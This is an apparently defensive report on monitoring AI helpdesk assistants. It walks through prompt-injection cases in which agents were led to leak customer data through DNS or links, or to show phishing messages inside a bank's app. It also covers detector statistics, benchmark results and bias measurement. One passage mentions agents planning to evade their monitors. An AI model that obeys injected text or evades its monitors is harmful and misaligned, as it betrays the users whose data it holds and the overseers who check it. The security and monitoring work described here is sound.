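Within a year, researchers had found a way around the list. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Zenity Labs used the same kind of form to make an agent look up company names and deal sizes and send them out through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A computer normally has to look up a site's name before connecting to it, so if the name contains stolen data, whoever runs the domain's name server can read that data even if no page loads. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce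 finished fixing it on 18 August. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (OECD, 2026) records that, between these two cases, Capsule Security found injection flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that also worked through public forms.

A test at bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, showed that a prompt injection can do harm without stealing any data. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report that their security company, Blue41, sent €0.02 to a customer's account with instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it displayed a convincing phishing message asking them to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention genuine payments. Blue41 discussed several fixes with bunq, including giving the assistant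 fewer transaction fields, restricting links and monitoring for unusual output. The two companies then confirmed together that bunq's changes worked.

Outside researchers found all these flaws. Neither Faisal nor Poireault mentions an alert from the vendor's own monitoring, and bunq's guardrails were running but let the transfer description through. "No known exploitation" is weak reassurance because a successful attack may leave little evidence, and the victim may have none of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked every time the researchers tested it. The agent read a poisoned email and sent data out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company computers might have no record of the request. A helpdesk company that lets its model provider run web searches or code might also have no record of requests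 sent from the provider's servers.

So far these are demonstrations by researchers, but Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing their own tools to attack AI agents this way.

### Signals of a leak

The cases suggest monitoring the ways data can leave the system. The helpdesk company can keep a list of the domains that appear in each tenant's outgoing links and images, and flag any new one. A shoe shop's assistant links to the shop and perhaps two couriers, so a link to an unknown domain stands out. The software should check each link's full address, since a long string of random-looking characters may be encoded data. Someone also has to remove old domains from the list, or it will eventually have the same vulnerability as Salesforce's. New recipients are a much weaker signal in replies to customers, because every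 new shopper has a new address. But if the assistant normally emails a weekly report to the same three managers, a fourth recipient is worth checking.

Reads across tenants are easier to judge. If an employee of the shoe shop gets a document belonging to the bookshop, something is broken, whether or not anybody attacked the system. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way for this to happen. To save time, a system caches answers to repeated questions. If it files them by the question's wording alone, a user who asks "What is my recent project status?" can receive an answer that belongs to a user at another company, even if the database separates tenants perfectly.

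The remedy is to store the tenant's name with every cached answer and retrieved document, and compare it with the tenant making the request. Any mismatch should block the reply and raise an alert. Zhang and colleagues also warn that when a task fails and another machine picks it up, text left over from that machine's previous session can end up in the new one.

Planted markers can catch leaks that these comparisons miss. The company puts a unique, meaningless string in each tenant's files, perhaps as a fake customer's order reference, and searches every other tenant's output for it. If the bookshop's marker appears in a reply to a shoe shop's customer, the bookshop's data has almost certainly leaked. The search takes little computing power, and the marker shows which tenant's data leaked.

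Markers are much more likely to catch bulk theft than the theft of a single record. Suppose a tenant has 10,000 customer records, ten of which are invented as markers. An attack that takes one record at random has a 0.1% chance of hitting a marker. One that takes 1,000 has about a 65% chance, because each marker has a 90% chance of being left behind and the chance of missing all ten is about 0.9^10, or 35%. A plain text search for markers also fails if the injected instruction tells the model to encode the data first. Giving each invented customer a working email address helps detect leaks of encoded data. Nobody has a reason to write to those addresses, so if spam arrives at one, the records have leaked.

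Companies often also scan outgoing text for personal data. This helps less in a helpdesk, where most correct replies contain somebody's name, address or order, so the scanner would have to identify whose data it has found.

### Checking text and checking actions

A check on incoming text runs before the model does anything, but it has to recognise an attack from the words alone. When Blue41 tried a crude injection, the detector caught it with high confidence, but a carefully written one was hard to tell from an ordinary payment description. Blue41 is a security company with an interest in showing that filters aren't enough, but its result is consistent with EchoLeak and ReLeak, which both got past Microsoft's filter.

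Zhang and colleagues list textual clues such as imperative verbs, symbols that imitate the end of a document, invisible characters, and an unusually large number of tokens for the text's length. Imperative verbs are nearly useless as a clue in a helpdesk, because customers routinely write "refund me" and "cancel my order." Invisible characters are a better clue, and so is any difference between the text a person sees and the text the model receives. Such a difference doesn't prove an attack, though, since marketing emails often contain hidden preview text. The company could remove hidden text before the model reads the ticket, which would block instructions written in white on a white background even if no detector noticed them.

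Text checks work well on data with a narrow format. If the field for a parcel's weight contains a sentence, the software can reject it without analyzing its meaning. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the types and lengths of all tool results and flagging any that read like instructions. They also suggest recording where outside text sits in the prompt, because models tend to give more weight to whatever comes last.

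A check on actions tests whether a tool call makes sense for the task, regardless of how the input is worded. A support ticket about a split shoe sole justifies reading one order and the returns policy, and perhaps refunding that order, but not exporting a customer list. This works against new attacks because an attacker who changes the wording still has to get the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest two further signs: arguments far outside the normal range, such as a huge payment from a tool that usually makes small ones, and users with few permissions triggering powerful tools through the agent.

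An LLM judge can compare the employee's request with the list of tool calls. If the judge doesn't see the ticket's text, the attacker can't address it directly, though some of the attacker's words could still reach it through a tool's arguments.

But many customers write to the assistant directly, so the ticket itself is the user's request. If someone asks for another customer's orders, looking them up does follow from that request. The useful check is then whether the person is entitled to see those orders, and ordinary code does this better than a model.

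Checks on an assistant's actions also miss harm that involves no unusual action. At bunq, the assistant could cause harm just by reading transactions, which was its job, and writing a reply. A company therefore has to check replies too, in that case for links and requests to log in. OpenAI's misalignment alerts also check actions, but they may come too late to stop an email from being sent.

A helpdesk company should put more effort into monitoring actions and outputs than into recognising malicious wording. A cheap text filter is still worth having to catch crude attacks.

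### Attacks on the computing bill

Some attackers want to waste the company's money or slow down its service. At $5 per million tokens, an ordinary conversation of 4,000 tokens costs two cents. One that runs in a loop until it has used two million tokens costs $10. Two hundred of these overnight would cost $2,000, a tenth of what the helpdesk's million monthly conversations cost.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish four methods of attack. An attacker can send enormous inputs, make the model plan and replan in a loop, or trigger many calls to expensive tools. An attacker can also send the same question repeatedly with a new random string each time, so that the cache treats every copy as new and the model has to answer it again.

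Each method affects different metrics. Tool storms raise the number of tool calls per user message. If the assistant normally makes three and one message sets off 300, the software should stop the calls. Loops produce repeated, nearly identical tool requests and fast-growing token counts. For cache evasion, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hit rate that drops from 40% to 2% alongside a surge of almost identical prompts. They also recommend comparing each user's cost with the number of tasks completed, which helps distinguish an attacker from a shop having a busy week.

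A growing queue of unfinished tool calls matters more in a shared product because one tenant's runaway tasks can delay other tenants' customers. The SaaS company can prevent most of these delays by capping steps and spending per conversation. It should record every time a conversation hits the cap, because a sudden rise in cost may be the first visible sign of an injected instruction or a bug in the company's own code.

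Cost is a poor signal for data theft, however. The poisoned ticket described earlier needed only one extra search.

### Does the whole system need watching?

Zhang and colleagues propose monitoring AI software the way security teams use endpoint detection and response, which means continuously monitoring computers and investigating anything suspicious. The software would record evidence at all eight stages of a request, from the user's prompt to the delivered reply, and connect the records. They argue that companies should treat security failures as a normal part of operation, because no complex software is free of defects and language models have failures nobody can eliminate. They also argue that the usual defences are not enough on their own. Testers attack a system only occasionally, and only in ways they have thought of. Guardrails check one input, output or sequence of actions at a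 time, so they miss attacks spread over several stages. Safety training never makes a model perfect.

The poisoned ticket supports this, because a team that saw only incoming text or only outgoing email could easily miss the attack. Someone who can compare the ticket's author with the owner of the orders sees it at once. The product cases also support this, because data kept leaving by routes the existing controls didn't cover.

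Zhang and colleagues go further and call the lack of system-level monitoring the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment, ahead of the models' own shortcomings. Their position paper has no experiments, and its argument doesn't establish this. If no model can be perfect, the same is true of monitors. The product cases suggest the opposite of the paper's claim. Microsoft and Salesforce ended the attacks by closing the route the data took, and better monitoring would at best have alerted them to the problem sooner.

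The proposal's scale is also a problem. It covers 14 kinds of threat and 43 routes of attack, with more than a hundred signals in total. If a company ran a hundred detectors and each raised a false alarm in one of every 10,000 conversations, a million conversations a month would produce 10,000 false alarms, or over 300 a day. Zhang and colleagues accept that legitimate instructions can look just like malicious ones, and that using language models to inspect everything slows the system down. As with misuse, simple rules can run first and pass only the risky or unclear cases to a model, but people still have to read the alerts.

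A SaaS company can't collect all these signals, because some depend on the model's internal states or the memory of the graphics processors, which stay with the model provider. Zhang and colleagues concede that rigorous logging is infeasible when a company can see only a model's inputs and outputs, and they ask cloud providers to offer more.

A narrower approach than the paper's makes sense for the helpdesk. The company should be able to trace any request from beginning to end, but raise automatic alerts only where the assistant reads records, where it calls a tool that changes something, and where text leaves the system.

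### After the data has left

Detection can't undo the leak of an order history to a stranger, but it can show which customers were affected and stop the next leak. It should also lead to a search for the injected instruction, because a poisoned ticket stays in the shop's files and can cause another leak whenever the assistant reads it. After ForcedLeak, the advice to Salesforce's customers included checking existing records for suspicious submissions.

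Further protection has to come from limits the company sets in advance. The most useful is least privilege, which means giving the assistant access only to what the current task requires. A helpdesk has to read strangers' messages and send replies, but it can restrict which private data the assistant can reach. For example, the search tool can take the customer's ID from the ticket, rather than letting the model choose it, and return only that customer's orders. The poisoned ticket then fails at step 4, however persuasive its wording. Like the hard limits on refunds, this rule belongs in the code, not in the system prompt.

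The limit works only if the company knows who wrote the ticket. Heaton describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, the researcher who made chatbots send phishing emails, forged a sender's address to pass as a real customer. If the helpdesk accepts forged addresses, the search tool will return the victim's orders. Before the assistant discloses anything personal, the customer should have to log in or follow a link sent to the address on file.

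Some tasks need wide access. Summarizing this month's complaints for a manager, for example, requires the assistant to read hundreds of tickets, any of which could contain a prompt injection. For such a task, the company can instead block ways for data to leak by switching off email, outside links and images until the summary is finished. It should also withhold fields that the task doesn't need, as Vissers and Van hamme recommend for payment descriptions.

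The software can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as a large refund or an email with an attachment. The employee needs to see the actual recipient, the amount and the full content, including whose data it contains. In the case of the poisoned ticket, an employee would have quickly approved a preview that read "Reply to customer about late parcel", but probably not one that read "Includes 14 orders belonging to a different customer". An employee who has to confirm 200 emails a day will stop reading them, so the company should require approval only for the few actions that need it. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking how often important actions go through without approval and how soon people reverse actions. If staff start cancelling more of the assistant's refunds within minutes, the assistant is either making mistakes or following somebody else's instructions.

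## How far can automated detectors be trusted?

Suppose 500 of the helpdesk's million monthly conversations are harmful, a base rate of 0.05%. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 450 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,500 harmless conversations, or about 9,995. Its precision is therefore 450 out of 10,445, or 4.3%, and reviewers will find nothing wrong in about 22 of every 23 conversations they open.

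Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 31%, whereas perfect recall, with all 500 caught, would raise it to only 4.8%. At three minutes per conversation, reviewing 10,445 flags takes about 520 hours a month, more than three people's full-time work.

The usual remedy is to run a second check on the flagged conversations only. Suppose it has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate:

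| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 500 | 999,500 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| Flagged by both | 405 | 200 | 67% |

Reviewing 605 flags takes about 30 hours. In exchange, the number of harmful conversations that nobody reviews rises from 50 to 95.

### Why two checks share mistakes

The 67% precision depends on the checks erring independently, so that the second is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation the first flagged than any other harmless one. But a guard model flags a shop's genuine "card declined" email because it looks like phishing, and an LLM judge will probably flag it for the same reason. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false flags instead of 2%, about 5,000 remain and precision falls to 7.5%.

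*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often LLM judges repeat a classifier's mistakes. It compared LLM judges with two cheap classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted answer, using 5,003 judgements that people had also made. When a classifier was highly confident but wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time for one classifier and 86.5% for the other. If the errors had been independent, these figures would have been about 50% and 48%. Sending only the classifier's uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money, but it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. Google got better results from a similar setup that used probes, perhaps because a probe reads a model's activations while a language model reads text.

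Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and calculated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a second good model from the same provider is a poor check on the first.

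None of these studies tested misuse detection, but the reason for the shared errors probably applies there too. A second check is more useful if it examines different evidence. For the "card declined" email, for example, code checks orders and links. That code will sometimes be wrong, such as when the shop has just changed payment companies, but alarming wording won't affect its result.

### False-positive rates in live traffic

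A detector's false-positive rate can be much higher on one kind of traffic than on another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used detectors of AI-written text with thresholds set to give 1% false positives on benchmark text. On the web pages it studied, one detector's rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones, although the method somewhat overstates these rates. At 4.5%, the helpdesk would get 45,000 false flags a month.

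The choice of "harmless" test cases can also hide false alarms. The first version of a detector for attacks on agents' memory was tested with failed attacks as the harmless cases, not ordinary use. A follow-up paper, *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), reports that the detector flagged 41.2% of 4,160 ordinary sessions.

Even a perfect result on a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial API that screens messages for fraud and abuse. In three of six categories, it flagged none of about 115 harmless English cases. But a detector that wrongly flags 3.2% of harmless cases could plausibly produce that result, and at the helpdesk it would raise 32,000 false flags a month. To support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a company needs to test about 3,000 harmless conversations without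 a false flag.

Tuzhykov also found that recall depended on who wrote the message. The API flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third-party reports of harm in progress when the settings it offers for such reports were not used. This matters for a support inbox, where a shopper might write that her father keeps getting fake bills in the shop's name. All 2,332 cases were synthetic, and recall fell to 67.9% on a small set written by a model family not used for the other cases. The headline figures, between 84.9% and 94.1% on English text, may therefore be too high.

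Long conversations give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and each error is independent, it will flag about 1% of harmless conversations with ten messages and 9.5% of those with a hundred. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens partly for this reason. The helpdesk company should measure false positives per conversation, because reviewers open conversations rather than single messages.

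### A benchmark for whether and when detectors flag

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests detectors on both decomposition attacks and prompt injection. It contains 6,219 synthetic traces:

| Traces | Number |
|---|---|
| A user splits a harmful job into steps, and the agent does it | 1,164 |
| Harmless jobs with several steps | 583 |
| The agent obeys an injected instruction | 1,881 |
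| The agent ignores an injected instruction | 947 |
| Copies of harmful traces in which the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |

Half of the split jobs also have unrelated harmless requests mixed in.

The researchers tried 17 detector configurations, 14 of them prompts for a general language model and three based on guard models. Each detector read a trace one message at a time and gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10. The first score to reach the threshold counted as the flag.

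They compared detectors by AUC, or area under the curve, which is the AUROC measure introduced earlier. Here it is the chance that a random harmful trace gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. They also recorded how many harmful traces each detector flagged when its threshold allowed false flags on at most 10% of harmless traces, and how many of those flags fell in the harm window, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the job. These are the results for four prompts with the model Gemma 4:

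| What the detector judges | Split jobs: AUC | Flagged | Flagged in window | Injection: AUC | Flagged | Flagged in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of all the tasks so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold | None |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
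| Suspicious quotes that a first model call picks out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The second detector, which judges content, performed close to chance on injection. Every injection trace contains the malicious instruction, including the harmless traces, where the agent ignores it. The detector gave 63% of those harmless traces the top score, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below 63%. Judging the agent's latest action instead solved this problem and barely reduced performance on split jobs.

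However, the 0.52 measures how well a detector tells successful injections from failed ones, not how well it spots injections in general. Most real tickets contain no injected instruction, so the same detector would raise far fewer false flags in a helpdesk. The company would also want to know about failed attempts, since the attacker may try again.

#### Flags that come too early

The in-window figures for split jobs are low mainly because detectors flagged them before the window opened. In one 72-message example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and emails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from messages 25 to 68, so a flag on the draft counts as early.

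The researchers examined 21 early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email or looking for a target's credentials, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no good reason. Most of these flags would be useful if they put the conversation in a queue for review, but if they stopped the agent, the company would be interrupting people whose requests might still turn out to be innocent. The content detector's 17% is also partly an artefact, because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raised the figure to 41%.

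The in-window figures are optimistic in another way, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same traces they scored. With thresholds set on separate harmless traces, Gemma's in-window results on split jobs fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

#### Flags on refused requests

An assistant that refuses to write a phishing email doesn't need to be stopped, so the benchmark counts a flag as false when the agent refuses before doing anything harmful. On most models, detectors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these traces because of the preparation before the refusal. The content detector flagged 82% to 99% of them on models where it had a usable threshold. It usually gave the refusal itself a score of at least 8, apparently because a message declining to help with fraud shows that someone asked for it.

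A refused request can still be a sign of misuse, especially if the account's owner then tries again by splitting it into smaller requests. The helpdesk company could count refusals per account and keep the refusals out of the urgent queue.

#### The false-alarm budget and other limits

At the benchmark's 10% limit on false positives, the helpdesk would get about 100,000 false flags a month, enough to occupy 31 full-time reviewers at three minutes per flag. Most of the detectors had a usable threshold at that limit, but under a stricter 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of Gemma detector and attack type had none, because too many harmless traces shared the highest score. Ordinary support tickets may well get lower scores than the benchmark's harmless traces, but a company would have to run the detector on its own traffic to find out.

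The paper acknowledges other limits. A single model wrote every completion and invented every tool result. Language models marked where harm began in the split jobs, and a second model family chose exactly the same message in 27 of the 40 traces it relabelled. Good results show that a detector can catch careless misuse, but not that it can withstand deliberate evasion. In the paper's small test, an attacker who could reword stored traces but not change the agent's actions evaded detection in at most five of 40 cases. The paper contrasts this with *SLEIGHT-Bench*, where the agent itself plans the evasion and a Claude Opus 4.6 detector never caught 20 of 40 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

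### Estimating how much misuse there is

When most flags are false, the number of flags is a poor measure of the amount of misuse. If harmful conversations at the helpdesk doubled to 1,000, the first detector's flags would rise by only 4%, from 10,445 to 10,890.

A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, subtracts the expected false flags:

share of harmful conversations = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

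This follows because the flag rate is the recall times the harmful share, plus the false-positive rate times the harmless share. At the helpdesk, the flag rate is 1.0445%. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 0.89 gives the correct harmful share of 0.05%, or 500 conversations.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 1.05% but the company believes it is 1%, the detector raises about 10,945 flags and the formula gives 1,062 harmful conversations, more than twice the true number. If the true rate is 0.95%, the formula gives a negative number.

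Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimate is:

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀ + *s*²*R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] / (*R* − *F*)²

Here *f* is the flag rate among *n* conversations, and *s* is the estimated harmful share. *F* is the false-positive rate measured on *m*₀ human-labelled harmless conversations, and *R* is the recall measured on *m*₁ harmful ones. When harm is rare, the middle term dominates. With 1,000 labelled harmless conversations, the margin of error at the helpdesk is about 6,900 conversations either way, so an estimate of 500 is meaningless. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 labels.

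The formula works much better for common problems, such as refunds that break a shop's policy. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge assigns the label of interest to 30% of cases, with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate. About 200 human labels are enough for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide.

For rare misuse, reviewing a random sample of the flags works better. If reviewers check 1,000 of the 10,445 flags and find 43 harmful conversations, about 450 of all the flags are correct, give or take 130. Dividing by a recall of 90% gives an estimated total of 500 harmful conversations, give or take about 145. This method depends on knowing the recall but doesn't need a separate estimate of the false-positive rate.

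Error rates can also change when the company changes the assistant's model, because the judge then reads different text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes judges by *J*, the denominator of the correction, which equals recall minus the false-positive rate. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models can therefore produce a confident estimate that the worse model is better. A helpdesk company that wants to know whether a new model reduced misuse should label conversations from both the old and new models.

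### Looking for what the detector missed

The first detector at the helpdesk leaves 989,555 conversations unflagged, and 50 of them are harmful. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the unflagged conversations, they have a 95% chance of finding none of the 50. They would have to read about 59,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If a sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations contains no harm, the rate of harm among all unflagged conversations could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 missed cases. If the detector had caught 450 cases and missed 3,000, its recall would be 13% rather than 90%.

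Reviewers will usually find more missed cases by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 5,000 conversations closest to it contain 25 of the 50 missed cases. A random sample of 1,000 of them should contain about five, and reviewers can multiply the number they find by five to estimate the total for the group. The company should still take a smaller sample from the rest, because a detector that doesn't recognise a type of misuse may give it the lowest possible score.

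Another way to measure recall is to plant invented harmful conversations in a copy of the traffic. If the detector catches 180 of 200, its recall on cases like those is probably between 85% and 93%. But attackers may use methods that nobody thought to plant, and an average can hide a type of attack that always succeeds. The probe that Alfano and colleagues tested caught most recorded attacks, but for 16 of 88 harmful behaviours it missed at least one successful attack.

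### Checking an LLM judge against people

Before relying on an LLM judge, a company should compare the judge's verdicts with human reviewers' verdicts on the same conversations. Raw agreement is misleading, because a judge that labelled every helpdesk conversation harmless would be right 99.95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a formal check of whether agents' answers were grounded in their tool results. The judge passed 6.4% of answers and the formal check passed 20.9%, so they would agree on about 75.4% of answers by chance. They agreed on 77.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.09. The judge applied a stricter test, so the low kappa doesn't show which of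 the two was wrong.

Judges err in different directions. In *SARSteer* (2025), annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed three unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 were clear refusals that went on to discuss the dangerous topic, much like the refusals the content detector flagged. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found a similar pattern in one of its tests, with 112 false alarms and two misses.

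*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found the reverse. Among 270 responses, its judge missed 26 harmful ones, mostly subtle, and wrongly flagged ten harmless ones. The paper reports these as a 9.6% false-negative rate and a 3.7% false-positive rate, but it divides both counts by all 270 responses. Its reported precision of 94.4% implies that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. A company reading a vendor's error rates should check which totals they were divided by. The two human experts also disagreed on some responses (kappa of 0.692), which limits how closely any judge can match their labels.

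The study closest to the helpdesk is *Catching One in Five* (2026), which compares an LLM judge with human review of live agents that carry out transactions. The judge missed most of the problems. The paper distinguishes defects visible within one turn from those that depend on information from several turns. A wrong refund can easily be the second kind, because each message may look fine unless the judge compares the amount with the order.

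Judges are also less reliable when somebody is trying to get round a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that, under these conditions, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than at recognising bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. No judge is best for every purpose. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared several on 35,508 responses and found that the ones that caught the most harm were not the ones that raised the fewest false alarms.

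For the helpdesk, two people should label each test conversation separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and then discuss their disagreements. If they can't agree on whether an email is phishing, the written policy probably needs another example. The test set should include refusals, warnings about scams and genuine payment reminders, in every language tenants commonly use. Running the judge on the same set several times is also worthwhile, because the commercial API that Tuzhykov tested changed its decision on 74 of 2,332 cases across three runs.

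Missing verdicts need separate attention. One judge in *UDHRBench* (2026) often refused to assess cases that violated the rules because its own safety filter blocked them. If the company's software treats a missing verdict as "safe", it will miss those violations. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, one model used up its output allowance on reasoning before it reached a score, so the software recorded the lowest score. Its AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500. In live use, such a failure would look like a month with little misuse. The researchers noticed that the number of different scores had dropped from 303 to 10. A company can easily monitor that number.

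### Matching the threshold to reviewers' time

A practical way to start setting a threshold is to work out how many conversations people can review. Suppose the helpdesk company has one full-time reviewer, who spends 120 hours a month on flags. At three minutes each, the reviewer can check 2,400 flags a month. The company can take the previous month's scores and set the threshold so that only the top 2,400 conversations would have reached it. It doesn't need labels for this, though it still needs them to learn how many harmful conversations the threshold misses.

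This works only if the scores are fine-grained enough. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave single whole-number scores in the benchmark, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless traces. A threshold of 10 flagged none of them, but it caught only 55% of the split jobs. Averaging several scores for each message allows more thresholds, at several times the cost.

A company that buys a detector should ask for its scores as well as its decisions. In Tuzhykov's test, the commercial API's risk scores perfectly separated harmful from harmless English gambling messages, but its recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. A different score threshold would have caught all the harmful messages.

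Automatic blocking needs a stricter threshold than a review queue, because no one checks the decision before it affects a customer. Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would block about 100 honest conversations a month. The company could hold the refund or email in those cases and put the conversation at the top of the reviewer's queue, ahead of flags where less money is at stake. The reviewer could use the remaining 40 hours a month to read 800 unflagged conversations.

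## How is bias measured in a live feature, and how is drift told from chance?

The detectors described so far check one conversation or account at a time, but bias usually shows only when you compare groups of customers. Detecting drift requires a similar comparison between this month and last month. In both cases the figures will differ a little even when nothing is wrong, so much of the work is deciding how large a difference has to be to indicate a real problem.

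### Three kinds of bias

Unequal decisions are the easiest kind of bias to picture. For example, customers who write fluently get an $89 refund more often than others who report the same split sole.

An AI feature can harm customers by giving some groups worse answers than others, even when it doesn't approve or refuse anything. Suppose a customer asks in Polish how long she has to return her boots and the assistant gives her the old 30-day limit, while customers who ask in English are correctly told 14 days. She may return the boots too late as a result.

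Demeaning content is an insult or a stereotype in the reply itself. For example, the assistant might explain a returns form in childish language to people with foreign names, or hint that they are trying to cheat the shop.

Each kind of bias needs different evidence. Refund decisions are in the metadata, so a company can compare them without keeping any messages. It needs the text of the answers to compare their quality, and someone who knows the correct answers. A person or a model has to read the replies to find demeaning content.

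### Rate differences and rate ratios

Suppose the assistant refunds 80% of claims from fluent writers and 72% of claims from everyone else. The two usual measures are:

rate difference = highest group's rate − lowest group's rate = 80% − 72% = 8 percentage points

rate ratio = lowest group's rate / highest group's rate = 72 / 80 = 0.90

The ratio depends on which outcome the company counts. The same assistant refuses 20% of one group and 28% of the other. The difference is still 8 points, but the ratio is 0.71. American hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A company that borrowed this rule for refunds would pass if it counted approvals and fail if it counted refusals, so it should report the underlying rate for each group.

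When several groups are compared, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is misleading in small samples because it can never be negative. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) uses this measure on groups of 20 invented people, each played by GPT-5.4 and choosing between two actions. If six groups of 20 all have a true rate of 50%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 28 percentage points. The study therefore uses a bootstrap test, which simulates the experiment many times with the same rate for every group and counts how often the simulated gap is at least as large as the observed one.

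### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with unlimited data, a company has to choose what should be equal. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 refund claims, and the assistant pays 90% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones in both groups. The only difference is that group A has more valid claims:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 800 | 600 |
| Valid claims paid | 720 | 540 |
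| Invalid claims paid | 20 | 40 |
| Share of all claims paid | 74% | 58% |
| Share of payments that were valid | 97.3% | 93.1% |

The assistant meets the standard statisticians call equality of opportunity, because a customer with a valid claim has the same chance of a refund in either group. It misses statistical parity, which requires the same overall refund rate for each group, by 16 points. The company could close that gap by refusing more of group A's valid claims, but that would break equality of opportunity. It could instead pay half of group B's invalid claims rather than a tenth. Valid claims would still have equal chances, but an invalid claim would be five times as likely to succeed in group B as in group A. The last row compares the groups on a third measure, how likely an approved claim is to be valid, and gives a different result from the other two.

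Equality of opportunity seems the best standard for refunds, since a customer with split boots cares whether people with split boots get refunds. The drawback is that somebody must establish which claims were valid. If the shop's staff tend to disbelieve one group, their labels will bias the measure in the same way.

### Paired tests

A paired test can measure bias without a judgment about what each customer deserved. The company takes a ticket, changes only the customer's name or dialect, and runs both versions through the feature. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the change. The tickets can be invented, so the test needs no customer data.

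Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, ran such a test on 3,000 real contact-centre transcripts. The 18 models graded human support staff, as a helpdesk would if it added a screen that scores employees. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed an irrelevant detail, such as the agent's name, and counted how often the answer flipped.

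Average flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%, depending on the model. Changing only a name associated with ethnicity flipped 6.0% of answers on average, and adding cues such as a few Spanish words raised this to 9.7%. Information about an agent's past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of answers. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

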